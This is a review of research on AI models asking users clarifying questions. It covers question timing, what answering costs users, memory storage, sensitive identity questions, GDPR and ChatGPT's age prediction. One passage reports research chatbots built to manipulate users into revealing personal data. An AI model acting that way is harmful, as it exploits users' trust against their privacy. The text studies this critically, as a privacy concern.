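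People read and wrote more words with the trained assistant but finished about 18% sooner. Some of the time saved may have been waiting time, because the trained model generated half as much text, with most of the reduction in hidden reasoning. The trained assistant also asked fewer yes-or-no questions, and its questions were about 21 words longer, so the number of questions doesn't fully measure the burden on users. Some people might prefer five quick questions to three that need a full sentence in reply, and the study didn't measure mental effort.

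It is also unclear how much better the pictures were. The gains of 0.0085 and 0.0160 are small, and the researchers acknowledge that a higher similarity score may not make users more satisfied. The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew the right answer, unlike a wedding guest who has never heard of "black tie".

The study is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated users to ask real people better questions. But it compared the trained assistant only with its own untrained version, so a larger model with good instructions might do as well. Both assistants also kept asking until the person stopped them, so the study didn't test whether the model can tell when no question is needed.

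The participants' behaviour also revealed a flaw in the simulation. They stopped sooner with the better assistant, but the simulated users' patience didn't depend on how useful the questions were. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. They propose simulating users who keep answering while important information is missing.

### When a question comes too late

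An image generator can wait for every answer before it starts, but when an agent works through dozens of steps, the need to ask may become clear only halfway through, after the agent has done work based on a wrong assumption. In an example from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, an agent takes 30 actions on a quarterly report before it becomes clear that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

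The paper expresses the effect of delay as a limit on the value of information:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the actions taken by time t that depended on the missing fact. If 40% of them did, a reply is worth at most 60% of what it would have been at the start. It may be worth less, since the agent also has to reconcile the new information with its earlier work. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo what it has done, which is true of a sent email but often false for a draft or code.

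To measure the effect, the researchers removed information from 84 task variants and supplied it later in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the task normally took. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so the results don't depend on whether a model detected that it was missing. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means the agent wasn't told exactly what to produce, and "input" means it wasn't told which data to use.

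| Task and missing information | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Using software tools, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Repairing code, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Repairing code, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

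In the tasks with software tools, information about the goal was almost as useful at the 10% point as at the start, but much less useful at 30%. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came at the first or second action, and the agent needed to know the goal almost immediately. Information about the input lost value more gradually, perhaps because agents could find some of it themselves.

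The paper's abstract goes further and states that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The coding results contradict this, since agents that learned the goal at the 90% point succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. Some of the coding tasks normally took a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which makes late information look more useful than it is. Each row also covers only 18 to 28 task-model combinations. Even so, the data don't support a general rule that an agent should stop asking questions after the midpoint.

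When the agents could choose for themselves, they asked late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%. The researchers conclude that this is too late for questions about goals. But the simulated office tasks used in these sessions were so hard that agents succeeded only 20% of the time when they knew the goal from the start, and 12% when they never learned it. Asking earlier might have made little difference there. Confirming the goal first is sound advice for easier tasks and for actions that the agent can't undo.

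### Asking about the task and asking about the user

Most of this research concerns details of a task, such as the colour of a car, a file format or a reporting period. Sturgeon and colleagues give a single score for asking, which doesn't separate questions about the task from questions about the person. Patel and colleagues' breakfast assistant learned to ask about users' preferences, and RAISE could ask for personal facts such as age and emotional state. But those experiments measured how well the meal or the advice turned out, and didn't test whether asking replaced guesses about the user's traits.

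Pranav M R and colleagues give one reason to hope that it would. They note that the assumptions a model uses to fill gaps in a request can include negative stereotypes. They also cite a study of shopping agents by some of the same researchers. When products had similar prices and ratings, many models were easily swayed by nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. An explicit profile of the user suppressed this effect. Stated preferences might displace a stereotype in the same way, but a nudge on a shopping page is a different influence from a belief about women or Hispanic users.

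Researchers could adapt the hidden-detail method to find out. They could write a request from a woman who designs dresses as a hobby but wants to wear a suit to a wedding, and hide her wish for a suit from the assistant. The assistant would be rewarded if its final advice fitted that wish. To succeed reliably, it would have to ask what she wants to wear and then follow her answer, even if her hobby stereotypically suggests a dress.

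The choice of reward would strongly affect what the assistant learns to ask. If researchers included gender among the hidden details about the user and rewarded the assistant for each detail it recovered, it would learn to ask about gender even when the answer made no difference to the advice. STaR-GATE could have a similar problem if the oracle knew the user's gender and wrote stereotyped advice, because asking about gender would then make that advice easier to predict.

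The simulated users would have to change too. In the October 2026 experiment, the program set each user's patience before the conversation began, so a question about someone's diagnosis would have been no more likely to end the conversation than one about the colour of a car. Training of this kind doesn't reward a model for choosing the less intrusive question.

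## What answering costs users, and how it changes the way they read the result

Even a harmless clarifying question takes effort. The user has to read it, think of an answer, type or click it, and wait for the next reply. Much of the evidence on this effort comes from studies of people searching for products or web pages.

### Seven seconds per answer

In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) had people look for a particular Amazon product. Participants read its description, which then disappeared. The program asked about one feature at a time, and participants clicked "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure" to say whether it was relevant to the product. After each answer they saw the 16 most likely products, and they could stop at any time.

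In one version of the study, with 53 participants, the program silently replaced wrong answers with right ones. In the other, with 48, it used the answers people gave.

| | Wrong answers replaced | Answers used as given |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product (average) | 11.4 | 21 |
| Time per answer (average) | 7.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
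| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

Users thus spent about 80 seconds answering questions to find a product in the first version and 130 in the second. Zou and colleagues think wrong answers misled the program, which then needed more questions to recover. A wrong answer therefore gives the user both a worse result and more questions to answer. Users answered a few questions wrong almost every time, so the wording of those questions was probably at fault.

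These people were probably more patient than most users, because the researchers paid them and gave them a definite product to find. They also answered by clicking, which takes less time than typing a sentence. Users who don't yet know what they want have to think harder about their answers.

Some users, however, value the thinking that questions prompt. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024), 65 people requested short documents such as letters and emails, and answered three questions before seeing the result. In the exit survey, 74% agreed that the questions had made them think about their request in new ways, and some wrote that answering was valuable in itself. In an earlier pilot, participants had seen little value in questions about their name or organization, details they could easily have added to the finished letter themselves.

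### Good and poor questions in web search

A poor question takes as long to read as a good one. Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, compared the two with 89 people who searched the web for information on set topics. One group used an ordinary search page. The other saw an optional question above the results, with up to five answers to click.

Experts wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those that pilot users rated the same way for quality. For someone planning a trip to Bellevue, Washington, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" A poor one asked what the person wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

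| Questions shown | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Relevant pages correctly marked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.86 | 67 seconds |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 2.17 | 69 seconds |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 1.58 | 56 seconds |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 2.96 | 90 seconds |
| One with every search, at least one of them good | 3.32 | 2.47 | 109 seconds |

People who saw only good questions found about 2.0 relevant pages per minute, compared with 1.7 for people who saw no questions and 1.4 for those who saw one with every search. Zou and colleagues conclude that a search engine should show a question only if it is likely to be good. This is sensible, but the evidence is weak because the study used only four search topics, and the differences from the no-question group in time and in relevant pages were not statistically significant.

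People who saw only middling questions were more satisfied than people who saw none, yet they found slightly fewer relevant pages. This may be chance, but it is a reason not to judge questions by satisfaction alone. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, a larger study by Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023), found that good questions improved both performance and satisfaction, while middling and poor ones did harm.

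### Why the third question can cost more than the first

An assistant that chooses well asks its most valuable question first, so each later question brings less benefit for similar effort. The effort may also grow, because delays add up and the user tires or starts to doubt that an answer is coming. In the October 2026 training study by Pranav M R and colleagues, people could answer up to 15 questions about a picture they wanted, and they answered a median of three.

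An early poor question also makes people less willing to answer later ones. In the web search study, people paid most attention to the first question. If it was poor, they engaged with a later poor question only 12% of the time but with a later good one 61%, so a good question could regain their attention. The poor start still seemed to lower satisfaction, which averaged 3.04 when a good question followed a poor one and 3.33 when it followed another good one.

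People tolerate more questions when the answer matters a great deal to them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had ten people discuss their own symptoms with two chatbots. One answered at once and then asked questions, while the other asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight of the ten preferred the chatbot that asked first, and one compared the experience to talking to a doctor. Ten people are too few for a reliable percentage, but the result fits the value-of-information rule.

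### Options, batches and a way to skip

Clicking an option is easier than writing a sentence. A-MPQC, a design assistant that Pranav M R and colleagues describe, makes use of this by switching between open, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions as the user answers or rejects them. Options help only if choosing one produces useful results. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020), human judges rated most of the results pages for a search engine's suggested answers as good.

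An assistant can also ask several questions at once, as Tix's program did with its three. The user sees how much work is involved, answers in any order and waits only once. But the second question can't depend on the first reply. A wedding guest whose invitation requires a uniform, for example, would still be asked a pointless question about suits and dresses.

In Tix's exit survey, 59% of participants disagreed that the questions were annoying. The true figure may be lower, because people abandoned 14 of the 89 requests and the survey couldn't include their views. Participants preferred the document based on their answers in 41 of 71 cases and the one based only on their request in 25. In the 36 cases where people revised a document, they preferred the question-based one in 18 and the other in 13, a difference that was no longer statistically significant, mostly because there were fewer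 cases. But the share who found the question-based document more useful also fell, from 56% to 36%, which suggests that corrections can replace some questions.

A skip button limits the burden of a bad question to the time it takes to read. People in the web search study could also ignore the question, and they clicked an answer 63% of the time when it was good and 26% of the time when it was poor. In the Amazon study, people took longer to choose "Not Sure" than to answer correctly (10.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.6), presumably because they tried to answer first.

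Users can overlook questions that they are free to skip. In a second study by Sayres and colleagues, the chatbot put its questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one of ten participants replied to them directly. One participant thought they were rhetorical. The researchers then tried a layout with questions in the left column and the best answer so far in the right, so that users could get advice without replying first.

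In a study, 130 people used both this version and an ordinary chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found the chatbot that asked questions more helpful and better tailored to their situation. Its conversations were slightly longer, at 4.5 turns compared with 3.7. Participants had no clear preference when asked which chatbot was easier or more efficient, or which they would use next time. Apart from conversation length, these results are users' opinions, so they can't show whether the questions led to more accurate health information.

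### Faulty answers after good questions

A user who has answered questions may also read the result differently. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested this with 180 people and six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, a smart lock or a car, renting a flat, planning a trip to New York and arranging a group dinner. Each person made three of these decisions with an AI assistant. Half the participants answered two clarifying questions before each result, and the rest got the result straight away.

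Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For the smart lock, one part required installation within a week and left open whether to install the lock oneself or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preference in two of the three parts, each time offering two options, each with a benefit and a drawback.

The researchers had prepared the answers in advance, so they could control the mistakes. Of the three answers each person received, one met all the requirements and the other two each broke one of them. For example, an answer might correctly suggest self-installation to someone who had chosen it, but mention that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone who compared the answer with them could find the mistake.

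Participants could accept the answer as it was or select the parts they wanted changed and write a request to the assistant. The table shows the main results.

| | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |
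| Time reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | Yes |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Named the fault in a request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Later reported having noticed the fault | 50% | 40% | No |
| Opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |

Participants rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness and generally didn't find them much extra effort. General trust in the assistant was about the same in both groups, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour. The shorter review time excludes the time participants spent answering the questions, so it doesn't mean they finished sooner.

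The clarifying questions made people more likely to accept the assistant's answers, whether right or wrong. People accepted correct answers 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones without the questions and 24 points more often with them, so they seem to have been about as good at telling the two apart either way.

Some of the extra acceptance was justified. People who answered no questions got a random option for each preference, so they had more reason to ask for changes. They asked for a different option because of taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% for people who answered questions. Someone who answered no questions might therefore reject a faulty answer because they disliked the hotel, without noticing that it was over budget. This probably explains part of the rise from 39% to 52%. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the paragraph with the fault, the rise in acceptance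 was smaller, from 57% to 66%, and not statistically significant.

People who answered questions were also less likely to catch faults in the parts they had been asked about. When the fault was in one of those parts, 60% accepted the answer unchanged and 23% named the fault, compared with 43% and 37% when it was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about. Each planted fault appeared equally often in both positions, so the difference can't be due to some faults being harder to spot.

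### Why being asked feels like being understood

People in conversation constantly check that they have understood each other well enough to continue, which linguists call *conversational grounding*. For example, if one friend says "Let's meet at the bank", the other might ask "The river bank?" *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) traces the theory to a 1989 paper by Clark and Schaefer and cites a finding that language models do far less grounding than people. Explicit requests for clarification are fairly rare among people. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a count of 418 in 11,800 turns of recorded speech, or about 3.5%.

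An assistant's clarifying question can have the same effect as the friend's question. The user states a preference, sees it reflected in the answer and concludes this part of the task is settled. But the exchange is evidence only about the preference. The smart lock buyer had good reason to believe the assistant knew about self-installation, but no reason to think it had checked the delivery date.

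Grounding would explain why people missed more faults in the parts they had discussed and felt less need to double-check. Zheng and colleagues point out that the assistant's answers could have had a similar effect. The parts the assistant had asked about matched the user's wishes, while the other part matched them only by chance, and people may read less critically when they like what they see. Familiarity could also have shortened the reading time, since participants had already thought about the options. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but researchers could do so by giving some people a matching answer without asking them anything.

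Users' sense of being understood can also be a poor guide to whether the system got the facts about them right. In *PAIR* (2026), a study of a conversational agent that estimates people's emotions, 14 participants said they valued its clarifying and follow-up questions. They rated its understanding at 5.45 out of 7 on average, but these ratings had little relation to the accuracy of its numerical estimates. Participants never saw the estimates, so they could judge only the conversation.

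### What satisfaction scores leave out

Researchers often use satisfaction to decide whether a question was worth asking. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) defines useful clarifying questions as those that lead to higher satisfaction. The questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment meet that standard, because participants who were asked them were more satisfied, even though the researchers had put the same number of faults in both groups' answers. Satisfaction scores therefore overstate the benefit of asking whenever users stop checking for mistakes that the questions did not prevent.

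If users accept 39% of faulty answers when the assistant asks no questions and 52% when it does, asking leads to fewer accepted faults only if it reduces the number of faulty answers by more than a quarter (0.39 ÷ 0.52 = 0.75). An assistant that made mistakes in 20% of its answers without asking would have to get below 15% when it asks. Some of the rise in acceptance came from a better fit with people's tastes, so the required reduction is probably smaller.

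Clarifying questions can prevent a mistake if they ask for the fact whose absence would cause it. Asking about a nut allergy can prevent a dangerous recipe, but asking whether someone prefers Thai or Italian food can't, though it may still make the user feel well looked after. A developer who trains an assistant to maximize satisfaction could end up rewarding both questions equally.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should check its own answer most carefully in the parts it has asked about, since users check these least. It could also show which requirements it has verified, or ask the user to compare the answer with one important requirement. Making that comparison takes the user more effort, so it makes sense mainly for serious decisions. They didn't test any of these ideas.

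The experiment was about preferences, and every answer the assistant gave respected the user's choices. It doesn't show what happens when an assistant asks about gender or age and then gives stereotyped advice or ignores the reply. Faults such as a salary figure that is too low are already hard to notice, and users might look for them even less if they felt the assistant had tried to get to know them.

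### Asking once and storing the reply

An assistant can reduce the effort of answering by storing a reply to use again. In the wedding example, asking "Would you rather wear a suit or a dress?" was worth 2.4 points, less than its burden of 3. If the same reply also improves the advice for a second wedding, the question is worth 4.8 points, which makes it worth asking.

Users can provide this information in advance by filling in a profile or writing standing instructions, such as "I'm a vegetarian" or "Keep answers short." They know what these contain because they wrote them. But standing instructions can affect chats where they aren't relevant, as the political opinions in Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's study did.

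ChatGPT's *memory* takes less effort because it saves most facts without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 saved memories from people who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without an explicit request such as "remember" or "note that". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 95%, among 7,051 memory updates. If ChatGPT saves a reply to a clarifying question, it would normally do so without such a request, so an answer given for one task may also be used in many others.

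Dash and colleagues found direct support in the conversation for 84% of the memories, but not for the rest. An unsupported memory is worse than a wrong guess in a single chat, because it can affect later answers and the assistant may treat it as something the user said. About half of all the memories contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in major career decisions.

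Even a correct memory can go out of date. A budget may apply to one wedding, a diet may last a month, and a fear mentioned on a bad day may soon pass. OpenAI's policy, as Dash and colleagues describe it, excludes short-lived facts, but ChatGPT can't always identify them, because a statement like "I'm looking for a job" could be true for a week or a year.

The value-of-information rule can help an assistant decide when to ask a question again. Suppose one user in ten changes their mind about suits and dresses each year. A reply is 90% likely to still be right after one year and 81% likely after two. With the 87.5% threshold from the wedding example, the assistant should check the preference again before the second year ends. "Would you still rather wear a suit?" takes less effort to answer than the original question. No study described here measured how quickly real users' stored facts become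 wrong.

An assistant that saves only lasting facts will also tend to keep identities rather than needs, because many identities last for decades while needs often belong to one occasion. It is more likely to save "works as a nurse" or "is 62" than "wants a suit for Saturday", even though the last is more useful for recommending clothes. OpenAI's policy excludes sensitive details such as race, religion and health unless the user asks ChatGPT to save them. In practice, 7% of the memories that Dash and colleagues studied contained data in categories that European privacy law specially protects, most often health.

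Users can view, change and delete their saved memories, but to correct one they have to know that it exists and is wrong. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, warns that agents can store more about users than users can see. It proposes a short notice whenever an agent saves something, stating the kind of information, why it was saved and how long the agent expects to keep it. If an agent saved a wedding guest's budget, for example, the notice could offer to delete it after the wedding.

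## Intrusive questions, refusals and false answers

A wedding guest may happily give a budget but refuse to state an income, although both answers take only seconds to type. Survey researchers have long studied such reactions because refusals and false answers distort their results. Tourangeau and Yan (2007) reviewed this research in *Sensitive questions in surveys* and found that misreporting is quite common on sensitive topics. The amount depends on the design of the survey and on whether a person has anything embarrassing to report.

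### Privacy, fear and embarrassment

According to Tourangeau and Yan, a question can be sensitive because the topic is private, because the answer could get the person into trouble, or because an honest answer would make them look bad. *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Yan, 2016) gives examples of each.

Income and the number of sexual partners are private topics for most people, whatever the true answer is. About a quarter of survey participants don't answer questions about income. *Potential harms associated with routine collection of patient sociodemographic information* (Petkovic, Duench and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 18 studies of personal questions in health care. In two Canadian surveys, about two thirds of people said they would be uncomfortable giving their household income, but only about 7% felt this way about their preferred language. Some objected because they didn't think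 income should affect their care. A question can therefore seem intrusive because the person doesn't see how it relates to the help they want.

People with the most to lose fear the consequences most. Baum, Dietrich and colleagues gave 9,035 people a questionnaire modelled on the American census (*Sensitive Questions, Spillover Effects, and Asking about Citizenship on the US Census*). A random half received a version that included a question about whether each member of the household was a US citizen. The table shows the average share of later questions that people skipped.

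| Respondents | Without the citizenship question | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 26.9% | 30.0% |
| Non-Hispanic | 19.0% | 20.9% |
| Hispanic, born in Puerto Rico or Cuba | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| Hispanic, born in Mexico or Central America | 9.0% | 19.2% |

Hispanic people from Puerto Rico and Cuba usually have US citizenship, so fear of the authorities explains this pattern better than general annoyance. People also identified fewer household members as Hispanic when the question was included (31%, compared with 35% when it wasn't). An assistant that asks an alarming question might likewise get less information from the rest of the conversation, even if the user answers that question.

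People give false answers instead of refusing because they want to look good. In American election surveys, for example, reported turnout has exceeded actual turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points. People also admit more when no interviewer is present. In one comparison that Yan cites, the share who said they had ever used cocaine was 1.81 times as high on a computer as with an interviewer. For marijuana, the ratio was 1.48.

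The list of possible answers can affect what people report. When researchers asked people how many sexual partners they had had over five years, the average answer was 2.6 with options from "0" to "5 and more", and 5.3 with options up to "100 and more". A guest choosing from a list of budgets may likewise avoid options that look stingy or extravagant.

Misreporting isn't always severe. Researchers can estimate it by comparing direct answers with the results of a *list experiment*. Half the participants see a list of harmless statements, the other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement, and everyone reports only how many are true of them. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true, without revealing anyone's answer. According to PoliSciData's *Sensitivity Bias in Surveys*, an analysis of 30 years of these experiments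 found that the bias in direct answers was often below 10 percentage points and sometimes negligible.

Survey researchers can tolerate a small bias because they need only averages, but an assistant bases its advice on one person's reply. Someone who asks whether their drinking is a problem but reports only half of what they drink will get advice meant for a lighter drinker.

### The EQUALITY study

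Designers may leave out identity questions because they expect users to refuse or take offence. For the EQUALITY study, Haider and colleagues surveyed 1,516 actual or potential patients and 429 doctors and nurses about asking patients their sexual orientation in American emergency departments (*Emergency Department Query for Patient-Centered Approaches to Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity*, 2017). Of the clinicians, 77.8% thought patients would refuse to answer, but only 10.3% of the patients said they would refuse.

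These percentages don't measure quite the same thing, so the survey doesn't show that clinicians overestimated the refusal rate by 67 percentage points. A clinician who expected some patients to refuse was right, even if nine out of ten would answer. But the researchers' interviews with 53 patients and 26 health professionals also suggested that patients were less likely to refuse than staff believed.

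People may not act as they say they would. In *Screening for Sexual Orientation in Psychiatric Emergency Departments*, Currier, Brown and colleagues (2015) asked 177 patients about their sexual orientation, and none refused to choose a category. However, these patients had already agreed to take part in a study of suicide risk, and people who dislike personal questions may have declined.

A low average refusal rate can also hide a higher rate in one group. In the EQUALITY survey, the odds that bisexual people would refuse were 2.4 times those of straight people. If 10% of straight people would refuse, about 21% of bisexual people would. How staff ask matters too. In *Assessment of Patient-Centered Approaches to Collect Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity Information*, a follow-up study with 540 adults, patients from sexual and gender minorities were more satisfied with a registration form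 than with a nurse's spoken question.

These results suggest that designers shouldn't drop a question just because they assume users will object, if the assistant's answer depends on it. They should test it with users, including those it is most likely to worry. The results don't justify asking everyone about their sexual orientation. A hospital can use that information to check whether it treats some patients worse than others, but an assistant doesn't need it to recommend a restaurant.

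Leaving the question out doesn't stop a model from guessing, and ChatGPT's misplaced Grindr recommendations may be an example. A designer who avoids the question out of caution may spare users an awkward moment but leave the model's mistaken assumption about them uncorrected.

### Reasons and optional answers

An assistant can explain why it is asking. Jacobson, Lor and colleagues (2017), in *Tailored Explanation*, tested this with 99 people at community centres in low-income areas. About half heard a short speech, written with local residents, on how researchers use personal details to improve the health of people who need it most. Everyone then said whether they would answer four questions if asked them in a survey. The table shows the share who said they would not report the information.

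| Question | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 35.2% | 20% |
| Race | 18.5% | 8.9% |
| Gender | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Age | 5.6% | 2.2% |

All four differences favour the explanation, but none was statistically significant, and the participants never had to give the information itself.

A poor explanation for a personal question can make people less comfortable answering it. Petkovic and colleagues describe two American studies that tested reasons for asking patients about race. In 2005, patients felt more comfortable after hearing that the hospital wanted to check that everyone got the best care. A statement that the answers would help decide "who to hire" made non-White patients less comfortable. In 2007, a similar statement that mentioned staff training but not hiring increased comfort. About a third of people felt less comfortable when the hospital promised that their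 own doctors and nurses would not see the answer, perhaps because the promise made them think of a danger they hadn't considered.

When an assistant asks a personal question, it should give a specific reason that the user can check, as in "The discount starts at 65, so are you 65 or older?" Saying that it wants to "personalize your experience" leaves users wondering what else their answer will change.

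Making an answer optional doesn't necessarily raise the response rate for that question, but it can protect the rest of the conversation. In *The privacy economics of voluntary over-disclosure in Web forms*, Preibusch, Krol and Beresford (2012) had 1,500 Americans fill in a web form with ten optional personal questions. Participants got paid whether or not they answered them, yet 57% gave their date of birth and 87% their favourite colour.

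When the researchers required people to answer two harmless questions, about the weather and their favourite colour, people answered 1.3 fewer of the other questions on average and gave their date of birth less often. Paying people an extra 25 cents for the same two answers made them more willing to answer the rest.

The high response rate doesn't prove that people wanted to share so much. Computer Weekly's *Web surfers keen to compromise own privacy, study finds* reports that although 93% remembered that the questions were optional, many said they had filled them in from habit, and some couldn't recall doing so. Chatbot users may also answer out of habit, since people normally reply to questions. An assistant can make skipping easier by giving useful advice first and explaining what a reply would add.

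### Whether an identity question does harm by itself

Some people find identity questions hurtful even when they can decline to answer. Petkovic and colleagues report that some patients replied "I'm human" when staff asked about their race. Muslims in a British study felt that a question about religion stereotyped them as a terrorism risk. In one of the American studies, 26% of Hispanic patients and 19% of Black patients said they would be less likely to go to a hospital or clinic that recorded race. Most of these studies measured what people thought might happen rather than actual harm, and people who opposed such questions may have declined to take part.

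Psychologists have made the stronger claim that the question can impair a person's performance. The theory of *stereotype threat* holds that people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group. Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson published a small experiment in 1995 in which Black students who recorded their race before a difficult verbal test did worse than Black students who didn't. White students showed no such drop. If this happened routinely, a question about gender or race could harm a user before the assistant had given any advice.

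Larger studies have weakened the claim. In 2004, Lawrence Stricker and William Ward published experiments in which they varied whether students stated their ethnicity and gender before real examinations. They found no effects that were both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. Kelly Danaher and Christian Crandall reanalysed the data in 2008 with less strict criteria and disagreed. They estimated that moving the gender question to the end of a calculus examination would help more than 4,700 additional women earn college credit each year. Stricker and Ward rejected this reading of their results.

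In 2015, Paulette Flore and Jelte Wicherts analysed the wider research on stereotype threat and girls' test scores. They found signs that journals had favoured positive results, which would make the effect look larger than it is. In 2018, they and Joris Mulder reported an experiment with 2,064 Dutch pupils. They had fixed the analysis in advance and found no effect of stereotype threat on girls' mathematics scores.

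A question about gender in a chat is therefore unlikely to make users perform noticeably worse at what they do next. An assistant that helps someone practise for an exam can still wait until the practice is over to ask such questions, since waiting has no downside if the questions are harmless.

### What people tell chatbots

People often tell chatbots personal things without being asked. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) quotes a student who types long messages to ChatGPT when overwhelmed and has shared fears that would be hard to tell a close friend. Another student didn't have this habit but had noticed it in friends and family.

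The task affects how much people reveal. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal data in more than half of ChatGPT use for job searches and for drafting emails, where names and work history are hard to leave out. People also shared personal data more often, and more kinds of it, as they kept using the chatbot. *PrivacySIM* (2026) draws on a survey in which 277 chatbot users rated how often they shared different kinds of information. They said they commonly shared details about work and education, but rarely their religion, political views or criminal record. Users may underreport what they share, because they can forget what they typed or fail to see what it reveals.

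People can be this open without trusting the companies. Participants in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) tended to disagree that their chats would stay private. They were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their emails, search history or devices, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. They might still mention an illness when they need advice about it, because they can see what they get in return and choose which details to give. A clarifying question during a task preserves this choice better than a request for access to everything.

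A chatbot's manner can also make people reveal more. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which people disclosed more to systems that seemed human or seemed to share something about themselves in return. For *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), researchers built chatbots to extract personal data, and the largest of their three models obtained significantly more than the two smaller ones. A high response rate therefore doesn't prove that a question was reasonable, since skilful questioning can also produce one.

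### The privacy of asking and guessing

When an assistant asks a question, users can at least see what information it is requesting. They can refuse, ask why it matters or give a vague answer. A guess gives them none of these choices, and they may never learn of it. The assistant ends up with either a sensitive fact that the user might have refused to state or a false assumption about them.

Guessing also undermines refusals. If a user declines to state their religion and the assistant infers it from a holiday they mentioned earlier, the user gains nothing by refusing. A "prefer not to say" option protects users only if the assistant also stops using its own guess about that trait, which is hard to guarantee because instructions not to use demographics work unreliably.

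EU law restricts how companies use sensitive information about people, whether they ask for it or guess it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, as well as data about health or sexual orientation. A company needs a specific exception to use such data, such as the person's explicit consent. In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the restriction also covers facts that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. The case concerned Lithuanian declarations of interests in which people had to name their partners, which could reveal their sexual orientation. In a case about Meta in July 2023, the court added that the restriction applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it.

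If a company's assistant records that an identifiable user is probably gay, the record can count as sensitive data even if the user is straight. It is less clear how the rulings apply to a guess that exists only in a model's activations and that nobody saves. Asking doesn't solve every legal problem, because a user who mentions a diagnosis to get a recipe hasn't necessarily consented to other uses of it. Age, gender and income are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive traits, but they are still personal data, so people have rights to see what a company holds and to have errors corrected.

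### Age and the incentive to lie

A question is of little use when the people it is meant to identify have a reason to lie. If a chatbot restricts what teenagers can do, a 15-year-old may claim to be 18. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, 80 of them claim to be adults, and all the adults tell the truth. Of the 980 people who say they are adults, 80 are minors, so that answer lowers the probability that a user is a minor only from 10% to about 8%.

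OpenAI therefore guesses users' ages with a prediction system that it began introducing in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The user's stated age is another signal, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, but the prediction can override it. OpenAI moves accounts that seem to belong to minors to ChatGPT for Teens, which limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role-play. When a user's age is uncertain, the system applies the restrictions for teenagers, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's New Age Radar*.

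When the system misclassifies an adult, ChatGPT sends them an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. They can't correct the error just by typing in their date of birth. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the images. After verification, OpenAI stops predicting that user's age. Verification isn't available for every account, and a current fault in the mobile apps shows the option to some people who can't use it. Users can also object by email to the use of their data for age prediction.

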